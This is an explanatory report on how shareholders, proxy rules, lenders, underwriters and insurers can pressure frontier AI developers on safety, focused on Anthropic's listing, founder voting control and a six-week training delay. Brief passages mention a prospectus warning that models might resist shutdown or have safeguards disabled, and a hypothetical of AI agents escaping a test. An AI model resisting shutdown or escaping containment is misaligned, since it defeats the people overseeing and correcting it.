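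Foundations have controlled companies successfully for a long time. One controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 77% of the votes and 28% of the shares. Variant cites research showing that foundation-owned companies earn about as much as comparable investor-owned ones, take less risk and survive longer. This makes it hard to argue that outside shareholders must be in charge for a company to do well. But according to the Harvard chapter, foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors identify strongly with their role as owners. The chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will, given their one-year terms and the early departure of two of them. A drug maker is also less likely than an AI developer to lose its position because of a six-week delay.

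### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. Dario Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

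Anthropic delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. It kept selling its existing products and continued smaller research projects, which will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another (IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

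The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Six weeks of Anthropic's computing commitments, at the first year's rate, come to about $8.2 billion, but the company probably lost much less because the chips could serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime. The effect on its position against competitors may matter more. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it risked losing half of that lead in six weeks.

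Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals, which counts against thezvi's reading that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. But in February it had dropped its pledge to pause, so no public promise obliged it to delay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the new measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them, so the founders can end them whenever they choose.

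Outside shareholders could not have blocked Anthropic's decision to delay training its latest AI model, and on the day they seemed to like it. The company's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The founders' holdings gained about $24 billion on paper. Some investors may have thought that better security would protect the company's value. Others may have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a new way to defeat encryption, or to the prospect of laws that would slow its rivals. Because the founders did not have to resist angry shareholders, the delay does not show whether Anthropic needs its unusual voting rules to act cautiously.

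It provides even less evidence about the trust. Neither Nolan nor WPXI mentions any role for the trustees. The directors they elected may have pressed for the delay in private, but an outside investor can't know. The public benefit duty allowed the delay but didn't require it, and the board of an ordinary company could probably have defended the same choice as a way to protect valuable technology from theft.

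Employees and critics may have had more influence than shareholders. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that the company was not a safe developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice after recruits told them this. Amodei is describing his own company, but if his account is accurate, the scarce employees whom the Harvard chapter describes as pushing developers towards profit can also push them towards caution.

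People who wanted a much longer pause did not get one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that governments should negotiate an international agreement. Amodei had already called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A pension fund that already believed AI could not be built safely could not hold him to that promise, and would have to convince four founders, or trustees willing to replace the directors.

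Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A longer delay would be a better test of its control structure, especially if a rival released a stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic's shares fell. Investors would then have a reason to object, employees' own shares would be worth less, and the founders would have to decide whether to use the votes they kept.

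## What can shareholders achieve by voting and engagement?

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still question managers, oppose directors and put a resolution, called a shareholder proposal in the United States, to a shareholder vote at the company's annual meeting. The vote is usually only advisory because state law gives boards the power to manage companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026).

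### How a proposal reaches a vote

Few shareholders attend annual meetings. Most vote by proxy, authorising someone, usually a company official, to cast their votes as instructed. The company sends them a proxy statement describing each item, with a card for their instructions. The American financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires companies under Rule 14a-8 to include eligible shareholders' proposals in these documents, so a small investor can reach every other shareholder at very little cost.

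To submit a proposal under the SEC's *Shareholder proposals* rule, an investor must have held at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. She may submit one proposal per meeting, with a limit of 500 words including her supporting argument, and must offer times to discuss it with the company. The proposal must normally reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement.

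These conditions delay proposals at newly listed companies. Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares in the November 2026 offering cannot file until November 2027, so her proposal would probably come to a vote in 2028. Investors who held voting shares before the listing might qualify sooner.

A company that wants to leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement must give the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files the final version. The SEC's rule allows 13 reasons, and the most important for AI is probably that a proposal deals with the company's "ordinary business operations". During the Vietnam War, for example, the Medical Committee for Human Rights asked Dow Chemical to stop making napalm. Dow argued that this was ordinary business, among other objections, and the SEC's staff let Dow exclude the proposal but did not explain why. An AI developer could make the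 same argument against a proposal to withhold every model until an outside evaluator has tested it. A request for a report on how the board decides when a model is ready would probably be harder to exclude.

If the proposal stays on the ballot, the company may print its own argument against it. The board then decides how to respond to the result, and faces more pressure when more shareholders vote in favor. Many funds follow proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. The Congressional Research Service reports that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the two largest, generally recommends opposing directors who ignore a proposal that won a majority. The other, Glass Lewis, expects a board to respond with talks and disclosure once support passes 30%.

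### What changed in 2026?

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, which said the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company excluded it. Companies and shareholders generally treated the staff's answer as final, although it was not binding. In November 2025, the staff stopped judging almost all of these requests. A company could still get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, which A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares to a rubber stamp. The staff stopped sending even those letters in August 2026, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026).

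Companies excluded 22% of the shareholder proposals submitted in the first half of 2026, compared with 24% in 2025, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026). *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that shareholders submitted about 789 proposals, down from 951 the year before. Other counts give different totals but also show a fall of about a fifth.

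The share of voted-on proposals that won a majority fell from 14% to about 7%, according to Zepralka and colleagues (a partial count in the same article shows a fall from 12% to 8%). The number of proposals for an independent board chair, which rarely win, rose from 31 to 98. This increase alone would have lowered the success rate, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that shareholders became more loyal to managers.

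Amazon's case better illustrates what the staff's withdrawal could mean for AI. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on only five, and four of the others reached the ballot, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). In 2026 Amazon sought to exclude seven, including one on responsible AI, and none reached a vote.

Shareholders can still sue when a company excludes their proposal. They filed six such lawsuits in 2026, after decades in which these cases were rare. Three companies settled, a judge ordered a fourth to include the proposal, and courts largely sided with the other two. AT&T agreed to restore a proposal on workforce diversity data, which then won 28.7% of the vote. A pension fund can afford to sue over one proposal, but an individual with $2,000 of shares probably can't.

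The rule may soon disappear, because the SEC proposed in September 2026 to abolish it and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). The SEC now believes that Congress never gave it the power to make the rule. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026), the SEC also argues that proposals cost companies too much and let a few investors pursue private aims.

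An investor would then have to send her own voting materials to the other shareholders, unless state law or the company's own documents required the company to include her proposal. A second change would make winning harder by letting the company vote the proxies it receives against her proposal, except those of shareholders who had ticked a box to prevent this, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). Shareholders who overlooked the box would in effect be voting with management.

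Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) considers the proposal likely to be approved, because Republican appointees hold every seat on the commission, but notes that opponents may sue. Corso's *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (2026) reports that some commenters warned the proposal would lead to more lawsuits against companies. At the start of December, shareholder activists were still asking Congress to oppose it (McRitchie, *Lobby Day*, 2026). The change will probably come too late for the 2027 meetings, but the rule may be gone by the time someone who bought Anthropic shares at the offering qualifies to use it.

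### What have shareholders asked AI companies to do?

Shareholders filed 20 AI-related proposals in the 2026 season, up from 12 in 2024. None that went to a vote won a majority, and median support was about 10%. The table shows some of the main votes since 2023.

| Company | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 21% (2023) |
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 20.1% (2025), 18.4% (2026) |
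| Alphabet | Report on the risks of using outside data unethically in AI | 12.4% (2025), 12.3% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% (2026) |
| Meta | Report on the risks of using outside data unethically in AI | 9.9% (2025), 10.2% (2026) |
| IBM | Report on how it removes bias from AI models, and whether this makes them less accurate | 2.4% (2026) |

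Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The fall is hard to interpret because shareholders voted on different requests each year, and the proposals came from both sides of American politics. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that campaigns on social issues, filed the Microsoft proposal, while the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the proposals on outside data.

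One example is the IBM proposal that received 2.4% support, which combined a familiar concern about bias with the suggestion that correcting for it might do damage. Social proposals from opponents of environmental and social investing averaged only 2% support at technology companies, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). IBM's shareholders may have been rejecting that political position rather than the idea that AI needs checking.

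Very few proposals have dealt with catastrophic risk. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) lists eight AI proposals at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. Three concerned data, and the other five concerned bias, misinformation, water use, effects on Walmart's workers, and Alphabet's audit committee. None focused on catastrophic risk, although the audit committee proposal covered AI's risks to human rights. The wider group of 20 included some on military uses of AI. These votes are therefore little evidence of whether shareholders would support outside testing for dangerous capabilities.

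Glass Lewis suggests that the audit committee proposal received a low vote because investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that they may also have thought audit committees already had too much to do. A proposal that cited the attack on Hugging Face and asked for a report on how the company contains its agents would at least identify a clear problem.

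### How founder votes hide outside support

The results at Alphabet and Meta understate what ordinary shareholders think, because the founders control most of the votes. If founders hold a share c of the votes and oppose a proposal that wins a share v of the total, support among everyone else is:

v/(1 − c)

Meta's founder controlled 60.8% of the votes at the 2026 meeting, which left 39.2% for everyone else. The proposal on outside data won 10.2% of the total, or about 26% of the votes the founder didn't control. At Alphabet, the equivalent controlled share was 52.9%.

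| 2026 proposal | Total support | Estimated support outside the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on outside data | 10.2% | 26% |
| Meta: report on AI and emissions targets | 6.9% | 18% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 68% |
| Alphabet: report on outside data | 12.3% | 26% |
| Alphabet: audit committee to oversee AI | 3.7% | 8% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.2% | 66% |

Microsoft has no founder with a large block of votes, so its 21% in 2023 needs little correction. Meta's 10.2% is about half that, but it represents slightly more support among outside shareholders. The apparent decline therefore disappears, but this doesn't show that concern about AI has grown, because the two proposals were about different subjects.

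The formula assumes that everyone votes. If a fifth of Meta's outside votes went unused, the founder's share of the votes cast would rise to about 66%, and outside support for the data proposal would be about 30%. Companies could resolve this uncertainty by publishing results for each class of shares. Shareholders made eight proposals for this in 2026, and none passed. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require companies to publish these results.

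Founder votes also make it harder for shareholders to resubmit a proposal. Under Rule 14a-8, a company can exclude a proposal on a subject that shareholders have recently voted on if the last vote fell below a threshold: 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. The thresholds apply to all votes cast, including the founder's. At Meta, reaching 15% takes the support of about 38% of outside votes, and reaching 25% takes about 64%. The proposals on outside data have had at least two votes at both Meta and Alphabet and finished below 15% each time, so both companies could apparently exclude them in 2027. Excluding founder votes, the emissions proposal at Amazon had less support than the data proposals, but it cleared the 15% threshold, so shareholders can resubmit it.

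### Private talks

Many investors prefer to talk to a company in private, and a proposal can help start the conversation. If the company agrees to some of what the investors want, they withdraw the proposal before the vote. In 2021, a record year, investors withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals, often after such an agreement.

It is unclear whether such deals became more common in 2026. Some investors told Westcott that companies were more willing to negotiate. But Zepralka and colleagues note that companies withdrew only about 15 requests to exclude proposals, compared with about 80 the year before, which suggests fewer settlements. Investors have less bargaining power when companies can exclude their proposals without anyone checking the companies' reasons.

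Small requests seem easiest to settle. The activist investor James McRitchie filed about 17 proposals in 2026 and settled 11, often in return for a technical protection for shareholders who nominate directors. An AI developer might similarly agree to publish its incident-reporting procedure. It would have much less reason to promise a delay that could cost billions of dollars, particularly if the investor asking owns only a few thousand dollars of shares.

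The largest investors have more influence but now face a legal risk when they use it. In February 2025, SEC staff cast doubt on whether a large investor that presses managers for changes can still use the short disclosure form meant for passive shareholders. Many large funds changed how they talk to companies as a result. Private talks are also hard for outsiders to assess. A fund may say it raised AI safety with Alphabet ten times, but its clients cannot tell whether Alphabet did anything differently.

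### Voting against directors

Shareholders can also vote against the directors they hold responsible for a problem. They could still do this if the SEC abolished Rule 14a-8. At most large American companies, a director who receives less than half of the votes must offer to resign, although the board can reject the offer.

Directors rarely lose. By 21 May 2026, only 18 of the 8,167 directors tracked by Boardroom Alpha had received less than half of the votes. After Amazon excluded its seven proposals, SOC Investment Group organised a protest against members of the committee responsible, partly over the proposal on responsible AI. The directors seem to have kept the support of 90% to 94% of the votes. (Westcott prints these figures as votes against them, but also describes support for directors as overwhelming.)

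A protest vote can have some effect without a majority. Votes on executives' pay are advisory, but when support falls below 70%, companies usually start talking to their large shareholders. Investors could use such a vote to object to a bonus that rewards managers for releasing models quickly. Opposing directors at Anthropic would achieve less, because the trust chooses most of the board and the founders have enough votes to elect the rest.

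### Funds that cannot sell

Index funds cannot threaten to sell a company that remains in their index, so they must rely on votes and talks with the company. Because these funds also own most other large companies, their investors have a reason to care if an AI developer damages the rest of the economy.

The managers of these funds have weaker reasons to act. A manager that spends money investigating one developer's safety tests bears the whole cost, while rival funds share any benefit. It may also be reluctant to oppose a developer whose staff pension plan it wants to run. Many funds therefore apply standard voting policies or follow a proxy adviser such as ISS. In 2026 social proposals averaged 34% support when ISS backed them and 10% when it didn't. The advice may not have caused the whole difference, since ISS and investors may favour the same well-drafted proposals. Still, convincing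 ISS looks like a better use of time than writing to hundreds of funds.

Some large investors have said what they expect from companies on AI. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said that boards should take responsibility for AI and that companies should manage its risks and be open about how they use it. Legal & General, a British asset manager, also emphasises board oversight, risk management and transparency. BlackRock generally leaves the details to directors and asks how they oversee risks that could affect the company's finances.

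These expectations are broad enough to apply to a bank or a supermarket as well as a frontier developer. A developer could meet them by setting up a board committee and publishing an annual report, without delaying any model. They would be more useful if they included the action a fund would take when a developer fell short, such as voting against the head of the committee that oversees safety after an undisclosed security breach.

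### Do companies change after a minority vote?

Microsoft would probably have published its first report on responsible AI without shareholder pressure, because it had promised an annual report of this kind when it made its White House commitments in July 2023. The report came out in May 2024, five months after 21% of shareholder votes supported a report on AI misinformation. The vote may have influenced what Microsoft's report covered, but there is no public evidence that it did.

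Shareholders have a stronger record of changing how companies govern themselves. In 2002, 61% of S&P 500 companies elected only some of their directors each year, which protects a board from challengers. By 2022, after years of shareholder proposals against the practice, only 12% did. However, many of those proposals won majorities, and proxy advisers opposed directors who ignored them. Shareholders also spent years proposing advisory votes on executive pay before Congress made them compulsory in 2010. By then the financial crisis had made bankers' pay a political issue, so the proposals do not fully explain the law.

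Researchers could isolate the effect of a vote by comparing companies where a proposal won slightly more than 30% of the vote, the level at which Glass Lewis expects a response, with companies where it won slightly less. They can't do this for the AI proposals of 2026, because none in the season's count won more than 26%.

### Did shareholders' votes warn Meta?

Shareholders who wanted Meta to report on how it protected children lost every vote on the issue before the company's settlement of up to $18 billion over children's safety. The votes seem to have been an early warning.

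But investors had plenty of other warnings. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal documents about the effects of Instagram on teenagers, and in 2023 dozens of American states sued Meta. Shareholders who voted for the proposals may have been responding to the same evidence as the states' lawyers. If so, an investor who read the news would have learned little more from the votes.

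Meta's case also attracts attention because the company ended up paying. Suppose shareholders file proposals about social harms at 200 companies, and eight of those companies later pay a large settlement, compared with 1% of other companies. Companies that received a proposal would be four times as likely to pay a large settlement, but 96% of them would not pay one. An investor could reasonably treat a proposal as a reason to investigate, but not as a forecast. Nobody has calculated these proportions for AI.

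The comparison with AI works best for harms that build up gradually and give someone a reason to sue, such as misuse of personal data or chatbots that endanger children. A catastrophic accident might come without years of smaller claims, and the developer could not pay for the damage.

The settlement shows how a founder can have the power to prevent a cost that falls mostly on other shareholders. If Meta pays the full $18 billion, Mark Zuckerberg's 13% stake means he bears about $2.3 billion of it, and the shareholders he could outvote bear the other $15.7 billion.

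## What leverage do lenders, underwriters and insurers have?

Even a founder who controls every shareholder vote has to accept a bank's terms to borrow from it. Banks also sell a company's shares to the public, and insurers pay for some of its accidents. These firms can lose money when a frontier developer has a serious accident, so they have their own reasons to ask about safety.

### What a loan agreement can require

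A covenant is a promise that a borrower makes in a loan agreement. For example, a covenant might require a company to deliver accounts every quarter or forbid it to borrow more than four times its annual profit. If the company breaks a covenant, the lenders can stop advancing money, raise the interest rate or demand the loan back. They can also forgive the breach, often for a fee, and a majority of the lenders can usually decide this for all of them.

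A bank could write a safety covenant in the same way. A developer might promise to report serious security breaches within three days, or not to release a new model until a named evaluator has tested it.

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to want such promises. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion at 8% interest and is considering a risky release. If the release doubles the company's value, the lenders still receive $800 million a year. If it ruins the company, they could lose most of the $10 billion. But lenders also lose if caution leaves the developer unable to pay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slow growth could increase the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A lender might therefore insist on a two-week test but oppose a six-month delay.

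Demanding early repayment is also an awkward penalty. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion of interest on its cash in the first half of 2026, so it could repay a bank and carry on. A developer with less cash might go bankrupt, which would hurt the lenders too. Refusing further advances would be a more credible threat, but only to a developer that needed the money.

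Some lenders have struggled to get even ordinary financial information. Before Anthropic's listing, banks offered investors $4.6 billion of notes that depended on the company's own credit. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that some lenders turned the notes down because they had not received the detailed accounts that borrowers normally provide. The wider deal still went ahead. Lenders that cannot get detailed accounts seem unlikely to get unpublished safety tests.

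### Who borrows for the data centres?

In the $63 billion chip deal of October 2026, the borrower is a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. The loan covenants bind that company, not Anthropic, so the lenders could hold Anthropic to a safety promise only if the lease or a separate agreement contained one.

Loans to data-centre landlords have the same limitation. TeraWulf, for example, has a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, according to capefearadvisors. A bank that lent against the rent could check the building and the power supply but would have no say over which models the tenant trained there.

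Lenders would also hesitate to enforce a safety clause in a lease, because the rent repays their loan. If they ended the lease, they would have to find another user for the chips. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them, UA.News reports.

Guarantees give many lenders another reason not to ask about Anthropic's safety. About $43.5 billion of the $63 billion is senior debt, which the borrower must repay first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). If Anthropic stopped paying and the equipment sold for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom would pay the difference. The senior lenders therefore care mainly about Broadcom's finances.

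In an earlier $35 billion deal, lenders protected by Broadcom's guarantee accepted 5.75% interest, while those exposed to Anthropic's credit received 8.5%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. The unprotected lenders have the strongest reason to ask about accidents, but they supply much less of the money. Broadcom could demand safety terms in return for its guarantee, though it also profits when Anthropic uses more of its chips.

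### Would selling bonds give lenders more influence?

Anthropic may borrow more in its own name. After the listing, Dario Amodei told CNBC that the company hoped to become investment grade and would like to use debt "at some point in the future", according to The Korea Times. An investment-grade credit rating is BBB- or better, meaning the rating agency considers default fairly unlikely.

A company's credit rating determines who can lend to it, because many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy bonds rated below investment grade, known as "junk" bonds. The American market for investment-grade corporate bonds is worth about $8.6 trillion and the junk market about $1.7 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. Bond managers expect Anthropic to fall one or two notches short of investment grade, and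 some junior debt from its financing deals has traded at yields above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026).

A rating agency could therefore have more influence than any single bank if it treated poor security or hidden incidents as a threat to repayment. So far, investors have talked about other factors. One portfolio manager quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) expected the rating to depend on Anthropic's spending commitments, short history and circular deals with suppliers.

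Creditors have a reason to ignore the very worst outcomes. thezvi observes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Neither a higher interest rate nor a covenant can compensate a lender for that.

Lenders will probably have the most bargaining power before Anthropic reaches investment grade. In September 2026, a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion over five years. Anthropic provided guarantees and pledged its assets as collateral, but the banks will release both if two of the three main credit rating agencies rate it investment grade.

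### What happened when banks set common standards?

If one bank demands safety tests, a developer can borrow from another. In 2003, ten banks adopted the Equator Principles to address a similar problem in financing dams, mines and pipelines. Around 130 institutions eventually joined them. The principles cover project finance, in which the project's own income repays the loan, for projects that cost at least $10 million.

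Banks sort projects by how much environmental and social harm they could cause. For the riskiest projects, the borrower must study the likely harm, consult the people affected and agree on a plan to reduce it. An outside expert reviews the work, and the borrower promises in loan covenants to follow the plan. Banks could use the same steps for AI, assessing dangerous capabilities instead of pollution and using a model evaluator as the outside expert.

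The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States shows how little these steps can achieve once a project is under way. Seventeen banks, most of them signatories, agreed to lend $2.5 billion. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe objected that the route threatened its water and sacred sites. After large protests, the Dutch bank ING sold its $120 million share of the loan in 2017, less than 5% of the total. Several other banks sold theirs too, but selling a loan only changes who collects the interest. The borrower kept the money, and the pipeline opened that year.

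The standard also depends on banks staying in the group. Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo left in 2024, and the first two are now arranging loans for Anthropic's chips. A bank that followed the principles strictly could still approve a data centre for its low water use and careful construction, whatever models its tenant intended to train.

### Could a cheaper loan pay for a delay?

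The interest rate on a sustainability-linked loan falls or rises depending on whether the borrower meets a target. The Dutch company Philips took out one of the first such loans in 2017, a €1 billion credit line whose rate depended on its sustainability rating. The rate on these loans usually changes by around 0.05 percentage points and seldom by more than 0.10. In 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned that the market suffered from weak incentives, conflicts of interest and targets that were too easy.

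The interest rate on Anthropic's $15 billion credit line depends on the company's credit rating. The Business Times reports that Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate with an A rating and 1.25 points above it with a BBB- rating. The banks could also offer a similar discount for outside safety testing.

Suppose, for comparison, that Anthropic borrows the full $15 billion and that delaying a model for six weeks lowers its revenue by 5% over that period. Its revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day, so the delay would reduce its revenue by roughly $386 million.

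| Change in the interest rate | Value over one year on $15 billion | Share of the $386 million in lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points, typical of sustainability-linked loans | $7.5 million | 2% |
| 0.50 points, the gap between A and BBB- on Anthropic's credit line | $75 million | 19% |
| 4 points, the penalty for missing revenue targets in Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom | $600 million | 155% |

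The delay might reduce profit by less than the $386 million in lost sales, because serving fewer customers could save some computing costs. Those costs came to about 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Even if Anthropic saved all of them on the lost sales, the delay would still cost it $162 million, more than 20 times the typical discount. To cover the full $386 million, the banks would have to cut the rate by about 2.6 percentage points for a year. A cut that large would leave them almost nothing above the benchmark, even on a loan to a borrower with a much lower credit rating.

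A $7.5 million discount could still pay for an outside evaluation or a better incident-reporting system, so linked loans seem suitable for rewarding inexpensive practices. But the discount helps only developers that borrow, and at the end of June 2026 Anthropic's current debt consisted of its convertible notes to Amazon.

### What must underwriters find out?

Underwriters are banks that buy new shares from a company and resell them to investors. Nearly two dozen of them worked on Anthropic's offering, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company and its underwriters if the offering documents contain an important false statement or leave out a fact needed to keep the documents from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but an underwriter can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably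 and had good grounds to believe what the documents said.

A court can make an underwriter pay up to the total price of the shares it agreed to sell, which gives banks a strong reason to question executives and compare their claims with internal records. Banks that had sold bonds for the telecoms company WorldCom before its accounting fraud came to light paid about $6 billion in settlements, including about $2.6 billion from Citigroup.

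A careful bank might ask a frontier developer for its log of security incidents. If the log showed that agents had already escaped from a test, a prospectus that described escapes only as a possibility could mislead investors. The bank's lawyers would want the company to correct the prospectus, whether or not they cared about AI safety.

Anthropic's prospectus contained 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Anthropic told investors that models might "resist shutdown" and that safeguards could become outdated or be disabled by accident. It also disclosed that it checks customers' identities differently depending on how they access its models. Security researchers and business customers can now ask Anthropic about each of these weaknesses.

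Anthropic also did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. The company had said earlier that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in one sample week in July, but an investor cannot tell from one week whether that share was rising or falling.

The law requires a company to describe its risks but lets it keep taking them. A detailed warning can even protect the company, because investors will struggle to claim that it hid a risk it described. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, says that companies going public commonly include long lists of risks. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of candour, although some of the details are useful.

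Underwriters are also responsible only for how the documents describe the company at the time of the sale. If Anthropic releases a dangerous model a year later, its underwriters have no duty to test it. Private share sales, such as OpenAI's funding rounds and the $26 billion that chip and cloud companies put into Anthropic, do not carry the same liability.

### Do the fees discourage hard questions?

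Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each earned more than $110 million from Anthropic's offering, according to Hindustan Times. Together they received at least 40% of the $550 million the company paid its underwriters. Banks normally earn such a fee only if the sale happens, so a bank that persuaded a developer to postpone its listing until it had fixed its security would risk losing its fee.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank would earn a $110 million fee from a sale but sees a 1% chance that a hidden incident will later cost it $3 billion in a lawsuit. The expected cost is $30 million, so the bank has good reason to spend several million dollars looking for the incident and making sure the prospectus mentions it. Because the fee is larger than the expected cost, the bank has no financial reason to give up the sale once it has made full disclosure.

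The prospect of future business gives banks the same incentive. Morgan Stanley led the $15 billion credit line and is arranging part of the chip financing. Both lead banks took part in a $2.5 billion credit line in May 2025, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic closes $2.5 billion credit facility*. Both also lent to OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI may go public next. A bank known for delaying offerings over safety might lose that work to a competitor.

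Underwriters could have more effect if they acted before the sale became urgent. A bank advising a developer a year before its listing could recommend an outside security review to make the prospectus easier to defend. The developer might agree, since a review costs far less than a delayed offering.

### How an insurer can change a customer's behaviour

Insurers set premiums by estimating how often customers will make claims and how large the claims will be. Suppose a shop's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The loss averages $100,000 a year, and the insurer might charge $150,000 to also cover its costs and the uncertainty. If tests and a limit on the agent's spending halved the chance of a loss, the insurer could charge $90,000. The shop would save $60,000 a year, which might pay for the tests.

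Insurance can also make people careless, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Insurers limit this by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, refusing certain claims and setting conditions of cover.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI. Insurers required companies to use multi-factor authentication, in which users need a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code on a phone. According to an opinion article in Observer, companies that wanted to stay insured adopted it. The requirement was cheap to meet and fairly easy to describe, and it reduced a common cause of claims. A requirement to "train the model safely" has none of these advantages, but an insurer could require a company to limit what its AI agents can spend or delete.

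The precedent also has limits. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. Insurers raised prices after losses, but often had to trust customers' answers to a questionnaire. AI models change much faster than the cyber insurance market did.

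An insurer may have a reason to reduce harm that individual customers ignore. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who installs a fire-resistant roof also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever a fire does not spread. Similarly, an insurer that covered thousands of businesses using one AI model would gain a great deal if the developer fixed a dangerous fault.

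### Why are insurers excluding AI?

Most existing business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that insurers never priced in. In 2025 the insurer AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. An executive at another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology "too much of a black box".

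CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval gives an insurer the option to exclude AI when it renews a policy, so these figures do not show how many businesses have lost cover.

An insurance exclusion mainly affects the businesses that use AI. A hospital that can't insure an AI system might cancel it or ask the developer to accept more of the risk. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to models from careful and careless developers, so it gives neither group a reason to improve and could reduce spending on AI without making any of it safer.

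Some insurers distinguish between AI systems. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool and covers the tool's performance, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI before agreeing to cover them. According to CSIS, these specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is enough to cover many business mistakes but very little for a frontier developer.

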